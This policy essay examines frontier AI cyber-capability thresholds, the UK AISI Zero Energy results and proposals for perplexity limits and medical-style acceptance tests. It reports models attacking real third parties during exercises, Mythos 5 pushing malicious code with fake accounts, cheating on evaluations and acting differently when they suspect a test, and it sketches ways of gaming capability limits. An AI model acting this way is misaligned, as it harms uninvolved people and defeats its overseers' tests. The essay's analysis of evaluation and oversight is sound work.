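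Outside evidence for the rating came in December. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of the released model and its successor on a simulated company network. The institute, a government body, built the network with the security firm SpecterOps over five months. Its earlier networks each contained a weak path for models to find, but this one, called Zero Energy, had none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

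| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The results fit the second part of the definition best, because the models formed their own hypotheses, built tools and broke into a hardened network without human help. They are much weaker evidence for the first part, which requires success against many real systems, because the test used one simulated network.

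GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts the lower 95% confidence bound on its success rate on this network at about 74%. Its success rate against real targets is much less certain. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company's defenders might notice an intruder who spends 15 hours exploring its network. The institute also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which is right for measuring capability but means the results don't show what an ordinary user could do.

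Another evaluator, Irregular, reached a more cautious conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The two evaluators used different tests, so both can be right about what they observed. Whether GPT-6 Astra is Critical under OpenAI's definition depends partly on how well defended a network must be to count as hardened, which the definition leaves to judgement.

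OpenAI had already given both models the higher rating, which required it to add safeguards. An outside check matters more when a company rates its model below a threshold, because the company then avoids having to add them. Tests are also much weaker evidence in that case. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve Zero Energy with the time and tools it had, but it might have succeeded with other tools or better instructions.

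A large developer could easily afford enough tests to show that a model's success rate is below 1 in 1,000. This takes about 3,000 straight failures, which would cost roughly half a million dollars at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. The bigger obstacle is that those failures would be weak evidence about networks that differ from the test.

Tests also quickly become too easy for new models. No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026. The institute's chief executive said he had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. Once every new model passes a test, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which models remain below a threshold, and building a harder test takes months.

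### What governments require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities for each major danger, including cyberattacks. It may add risk estimates. It must leave a safety margin for error and explain why its tiers keep the danger acceptable. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the overall risk acceptable.

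The code does not set an acceptable level of risk, so companies still choose their own limits, although the EU's AI Office can question their reasoning. The code does require at least one risk tier that the model has not reached, so a company whose model reaches its highest tier would need to define a new one above it. OpenAI signed the code, and Critical was the top cyber level in its 2025 framework.

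California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, also leaves the thresholds to the companies. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law describes catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it sets no maximum probability. A developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Developers may change their frameworks, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

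This makes a company's promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less by setting vague thresholds, which are harder to break.

New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Incident reports could eventually supply some of the data that risk estimates lack, such as how often criminals get past a model's safeguards and what they manage to do next.

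Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing the deadline carries no penalty.

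The accord's standards for internal controls are not due until January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Companies must therefore hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. An auditor could still usefully test whether a company follows its own framework, but that wouldn't show whether the framework's thresholds are any good.

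### A shared limit based on predicting text

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a limit that would apply to every leading developer. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *p₁*, *p₂* and so on up to *p_N* are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text of *N* tokens, then

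loss = −(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, while a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and to cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring what models do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. They think shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what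 would happen to a company that broke it.

A perplexity limit is less directly tied to harm than a capability threshold. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the perplexity scale. A regulator could set a precise limit without knowing whether a model just within it could break into a bank.

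Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had three drawbacks as a basis for limits.

First, a perplexity limit ignores reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and are rewarded for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability scale. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A perplexity limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

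Pachocki had acknowledged this gap, which is why he mentioned other measurements. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tried to estimate its size using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as among the best of these models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov stresses is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

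Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily manipulate the measure to evade the limit. A change in training methods can make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. For example, suppose a developer halves every probability its model gives to real tokens and spreads the other half over thousands of nonsense tokens. Perplexity exactly doubles, so the model appears much weaker, but a simple filter that removes the nonsense tokens restores the original model.

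*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an even cruder example. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, yet could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would notice tricks like these, but other changes are harder to judge. If a company switches to tokens that are twice as long, a text contains half as many of them. A model that predicts the whole text equally well then has twice the loss per token, so a perplexity of 4 becomes 16. Measuring loss per character would solve that problem. It would be harder to decide how to treat a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at once, perhaps for good technical reasons. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and sometimes train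 the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

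Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforced it. They note that a limit with a specific number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Their main concern is that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, so capabilities could jump if it ended or one company broke it.

Alongside loss, Kaplan suggests tracking how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry him, but a company could game them too. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours or more, so a tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded mostly failures.

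Anthropic has also adopted a limit that does not require measuring capability. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. An auditor could check this from dated records, provided the company is honest about when the model was finished. But the wait is the same however dangerous the model is, and it is shorter than the time the Security Institute took to publish its results after testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

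## Which clinical and legal practices could carry over to frontier AI

A company that sells software for screening retinas has to state how much disease the software must catch, then show in a trial that it meets that target. OpenAI's definition of a Critical model refers to many well-defended systems but doesn't specify a success rate or a rule for borderline results. Practices from medicine, courts and public buyers could make such thresholds more exact, although most would need some redesign.

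### Setting the limit before the test

IDx-DR, the retinal system, passed its trial because the lower confidence bound on its sensitivity was above a minimum that the company had fixed in advance. A developer testing for a dangerous ability has to show instead that the model rarely succeeds. The developer would set the highest acceptable success rate in advance, and the model would pass only if the upper confidence bound on its success rate was below that limit. A small or inconclusive test would then count as a failure, which would give the developer a reason to run a bigger one.

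OpenAI already reasons a little like this. In August 2026 it treated Astra as Critical because it could not rule that rating out, but it set its own limit on how much doubt was acceptable. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company also shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests raised concerns about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. That decision was costly and probably right. But unless a company publishes its pass mark beforehand, outsiders can't tell how far a shelved model fell short or how much better its successor had to be.

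A model's success rate also depends on the resources it can use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that raising the cap on the computing power an AI agent may use changes its measured capability. The written limit therefore has to specify the time, money and tools allowed for each attempt. Even a generous budget may be smaller than what a hostile government would spend.

Limits should also be stricter for worse harms. FDA's rule for glucose monitors allows fewer large errors than small ones and bars the most dangerous kind of error altogether, whereas AI developers often report one overall refusal rate. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests. If a similar test had 1,000 requests, including 100 for complete attacks on hospitals or power grids, a model could score 91.5% by refusing only 15 of those 100 and all of the other 900. Separate limits for each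 level of harm would expose this failure.

A model could fail outright for some behaviour, such as attacking people unconnected to its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the company's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, which is more than any sensible limit would allow.

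Sorting requests by harm is harder than sorting glucose readings, because a question about a firewall flaw may come from an attacker or from the firewall's owner. The evidence also varies between dangers. The UK institute and the OECD held a meeting on thresholds during the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD's account of the meeting records warnings against holding every danger to the same standard, since cybercrime is an established problem and AI systems that act on their own are much newer.

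### Testing the right thing, with the developer at a distance

FDA's 2026 discussion paper proposes testing the finished medical product, not the general model inside it. A frontier model needs both tests, one without safeguards to measure what a thief could do with a stolen copy and one with safeguards to measure what a customer can do.

Evaluators often test a model only under conditions that differ from public use. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. The product can also change after testing. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's Fable model returned to the public in July 2026 after a government ban, it had new restrictions and handed more requests to weaker models. A test of the original version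 would be a poor guide to how the restored version responds to users.

Thousands of companies build products on the same few models, and each product has its own instructions and tools, so nobody can test every combination. Models that anyone can download don't have a fixed configuration, because users can strip out the safeguards. UK AISI studied removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable protein models as a possible remedy. This worked, but a determined user might be able to undo it with further training. Testing before release also comes too late to cover use by the developer's own staff, who may use the model for weeks before the public does.

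In the IDx-DR trial, an outside firm held the data and the locked software, so the company could not adjust its product to the answers. For a frontier model, an outside body would write the test tasks, keep them secret, run the locked model and mark the results. It would also need to check how the model achieved each success, because UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats has not shown the skill that the test measures, though the cheating may be just as worrying as the skill.

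Such testing is voluntary at present. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the British institute, which it had never bypassed before. Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating their own standards body to test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and is based on FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokerage firms. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that the success of such a body depends on design choices that people are making now. One of those choices is whether the companies that fund the body can overrule it.

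Outside testers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during exercises built by one evaluation partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access. Unlike a faulty camera in a retinal trial, which produces bad data, an error in a test of a model's hacking ability can harm people outside the test.

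Frontier models are updated too quickly for a long trial of every version. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. IDx-DR's trial took about seven months just to enrol its patients, so a trial of that length would have ended long after GPT-6 Astra had been replaced. Developers would need a short standard test for every version and a longer one for large changes. The FDA already lets device makers agree on a plan for some changes in advance, and a frontier regulator could do the same. New tools or more computing power can make an unchanged model more dangerous, so the plan should cover those too. The test tasks also need regular replacement, because developers learn from each round what scores well.

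### Who answers for the result

Courts hold the lawyer who signs a brief responsible for every citation in it. A frontier developer could likewise have a named executive sign a statement that the company ran every test it had planned, reported all the results and knows of no evidence against its conclusion. This would make it riskier to run a test five times and publish the best result, which Ontario's suppliers of medical scribes could have done.

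The signature has to cover things a person can check. A lawyer can check thirty cases by reading them, but an executive has no comparable way to confirm that a model will never help a terrorist. An executive asked to certify that a model is "safe" would either refuse or insist on wording too vague to be proved false. Penalties should therefore apply to false or incomplete statements, not to honest predictions that turn out wrong. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, similarly recommends real consequences for companies that hide known risks.

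Large buyers could demand evidence without waiting for a new law. According to the same proposal, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. New weapons have to pass safety reviews and independent tests before they reach the field, but AI has no equivalent rules. A defence ministry could make outside test results a minimum requirement for buying any model, instead of counting them as one factor in a bid's total score.

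Most buyers will ask only for evidence about errors that hurt them. A bank, for example, wants proof that a model won't leak its customers' data, but gains very little from proof that a criminal with a different account can't use the same model to attack a water company. Governments are the main exception, since they would have to deal with that attack too.

### One threshold rewritten

The table below shows how part of OpenAI's Critical threshold could be written as a medical-style acceptance criterion. The numbers are invented for illustration, and no company or regulator has adopted them.

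| Item | What the developer writes down before testing |
|---|---|
| Claim | Without human help, the model takes over fewer than 5% of hardened company networks |
| Version | The model intended for release, with its tools, and with cyber safeguards off |
| Test set | 60 different networks with active defenders and no planted weakness, built and kept secret by an outside institute |
| Effort | Up to 100 hours and $5,000 per network |
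| Pass | No takeovers, which puts the upper 95% confidence bound just below 5% |
| Automatic failure | Any attack on a system outside the test |
| Marking | Outside examiners read the record of every run, and an invalid run counts as a takeover until the institute repeats it |
| Repeat | For every new version, and whenever better tools become available |
| Signature | An executive with the power to stop the release |
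| If the model fails | The company treats it as Critical and adds the required safeguards |

A model would still need a second test with its safeguards on, whether it passed the first test or failed it and then got stronger safeguards.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, in all 12 of its runs, so it would almost certainly fail the criterion. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved that network, but one unsolved network would not be enough to pass, because the criterion requires 60.

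A fairly safe model could also fail. A model that can take over 1% of such networks has only a 55% chance of taking over none in a test of 60. If the developer tested 124 networks, it could allow two takeovers and still keep the upper bound below 5%, and the same model would pass about 87% of the time.

Zero Energy took five months to build, so at that pace one team would need 25 years to build 60 networks. Developers could share a set or use AI to generate variations on a few designs, though networks that closely resemble each other would provide much less evidence than 60 separate ones. With ten networks and no takeovers, the upper bound on the takeover rate would be 26%.

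The 5% also isn't based on any estimate of harm. In the earlier example with ten criminal groups, the tolerable increase in risk allowed one extra success per 1,000 attempts, which is 50 times stricter than 5%. Testing against that limit would take about 3,000 different networks.

### Disasters too rare to count

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and for small *p* the left side is close to −*np*. So:

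**upper bound ≈ 3/*n***

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Three million trials would cost about half a billion dollars at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on Zero Energy. A single failure would mean starting again with more trials.

Koessler and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration sets a limit of one in a billion per flight hour, the rate in the last row of the table, for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. Engineers estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates, because testing a new aircraft against this limit directly would take three billion flight hours, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail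 in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

Frontier AI developers layer protections such as refusals, monitoring and account bans, but they can't safely estimate how often all of them will fail together by multiplying the individual failure rates, because the failures may not be independent. A prompt that gets past the model's refusals may also get past a monitor built on the same model. Developers also lack the decades of records on part failures that aviation has.

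Even a huge set of records can leave the rate unclear. After finding its four break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of tests and training and found no others of similar severity. That gives a rate of one in 120 million, but it counts many runs in which such an incident couldn't have happened, because most of those models had no way to reach the internet. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which the company thought Claude could have got online. It found three incidents, or one in 47,000. This rate is about 2,500 times higher because it leaves out the runs in which nothing could have gone wrong. The four cases also aren't independent, since they all came from one partner's exercises.

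Representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed these comparisons with AI experts at the OECD meeting, and the account of their discussion is headed "Beware the analogy". Some participants pointed out that the risks of frontier systems are hard to estimate because the systems keep changing, have little history of incidents and can do almost anything. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds.

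The reply is more convincing about novelty than about generality. A reactor designer can list the pumps and valves that might fail, but nobody can do the same for a model that writes software, answers medical questions and runs other agents.

Older industries, however, offer methods of oversight as well as numbers. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In all four, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, producers have to show that they meet the standard, and outsiders inspect them repeatedly. AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would copy the way American agencies sort nuclear facilities and dangerous germs into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. These levels don't require estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion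 event, so they could carry over long before anyone has data comparable to aviation's. Someone would still have to assign each model to a level, which depends on the capability tests.

### Attackers, copies and penalties

The 3/*n* rule holds only if conditions after deployment resemble the test. Retinal disease doesn't adapt to evade the software that detects it, but attackers keep trying until something works. Suppose only one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. The model would look very safe in random testing, yet an automated search might find that prompt in a day, and whoever ran it could post the prompt online for everyone to use. UK AISI has built an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks (prompts that work across many requests) against the best-defended systems. It would be fairer to pay skilled attackers and record how long they needed, though the result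 would be out of date as soon as somebody invented a better attack.

Errors in a frontier model are also more dangerous because every copy shares the same flaws. If people hold a billion conversations a day with a model that fails in one per million, about 1,000 go wrong every day. Institutions can cope with 1,000 scattered mistakes, but if the failures come from one flaw that an attacker can trigger at will, they could all happen in one afternoon.

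Punishment afterwards works tolerably well for false citations, because the lawyer can withdraw the brief and pay the other side's fees, but it works much less well for catastrophes. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, while the same law treats more than $1 billion in damage from one incident as catastrophic. If a violation has a 1% chance of causing such damage, and the state fines the company only when the damage happens, the expected fine is at most $10,000 and the expected damage is over $10 million. Lawsuits would narrow the gap, but no company can pay out more than it owns, and money can't undo deaths. Penalties are more useful for skipped tests and hidden results, which an inspector can find before anyone gets hurt.

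### Models that notice the test

Retinal software analyzes images from trial patients the same way it analyzes any others, but frontier models sometimes reason about whether their situation is real and act on what they conclude.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examines the worst run in the Mythos 5 exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model used its open internet connection to submit malicious code to a real software project and create fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario in a simulation, telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not reduce the rate of attacks.

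The technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results. In separate simulations, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

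Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why the newer models attacked less. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from better training, but it may not if the models behaved well because they suspected a test.

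Suppose a model recognises 80% of its test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but attacks in 5% of the rest. Evaluators will measure an attack rate of 1%. If the model rarely mistakes real use for a test, its attack rate after deployment will be close to 5%. Running a million more tests would only measure the 1% more precisely. Evaluators can look separately at runs in which the model never mentions a test, though it may recognise one without writing that down.

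Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. That seems right, since a model that mistakes a real person for an imaginary one can do real damage. But good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Test awareness therefore weakens acceptance criteria most when a developer wants to use a clean result to justify a release, which is when the criteria matter most. MASAI's researchers could check the radiologists' work by counting later cancers, and the nearest equivalent for a model is to keep monitoring what it does after release.

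### Should governments approve models like medicines?

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, wants companies to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before they release it. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, describes this as an FDA-style approval system. According to 凤凰网, Hinton said in the podcast interview behind the proposal that convincing the FDA about a new drug costs around a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement.

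Two years earlier, *Certified Safe* (2024) made a longer case for what it calls approval regulation. Several of its recommendations are for groundwork that governments should do before applying the system to frontier models.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying the FDA's approval process would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, since developers keep altering a model and other companies build on it. Nobody can list the possible harms or estimate their probabilities well, and the harms may spread beyond the product's users. Carpenter and Ezell allow that a better version of approval may become possible as regulators learn and tests improve.

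The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition, so it can weigh the drug's benefits against its risks for patients with that condition. This approach would fit general-purpose models poorly because they have no equivalent stated use. The 510(k) route for medical devices would fit even worse, because it clears a product for being similar to an older one, while companies promote new frontier models for doing what older ones couldn't.

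Other opponents object to licensing itself. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing would shield established companies from new competitors, and prefers standards that grow out of industry practice. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech looks like unconstitutional censorship in advance. It proposes that the government support voluntary testing and give cyber defenders early access to powerful models. Under either proposal, a company could skip the tests and still release its model.

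In 2026 the American government moved towards an approval system for new AI models. In May, Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said that new models should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The executive order that followed on 2 June was milder. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as expanding voluntary oversight but stopping short of formal licensing.

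Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, even inside the United States. Anthropic found the restriction so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. The models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report that the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.

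In *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. In October, the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Just Security points out that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing without a basis in statute, which may explain why the government has relied on export controls and requests.

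The current informal system is a poor test of FDA-style approval because it lacks most of what makes FDA's decisions open to challenge. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and opposes pre-approval, thinks the informal system may be worse than a formal one. He notes that FDA has to decide on technical grounds, and that a vetting system set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Under the present arrangement for frontier models, "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". So a company can't write an acceptance criterion even if it wants to, and rivals and journalists can't check whether the government treated two companies alike.

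Some secrecy is reasonable, since published hacking tasks would help both attackers and developers who want to game the test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed benchmarks classified while publishing a regularly updated screen that developers can use to check whether their model is subject to review. The government could also publish the pass mark, since that wouldn't reveal the tasks.
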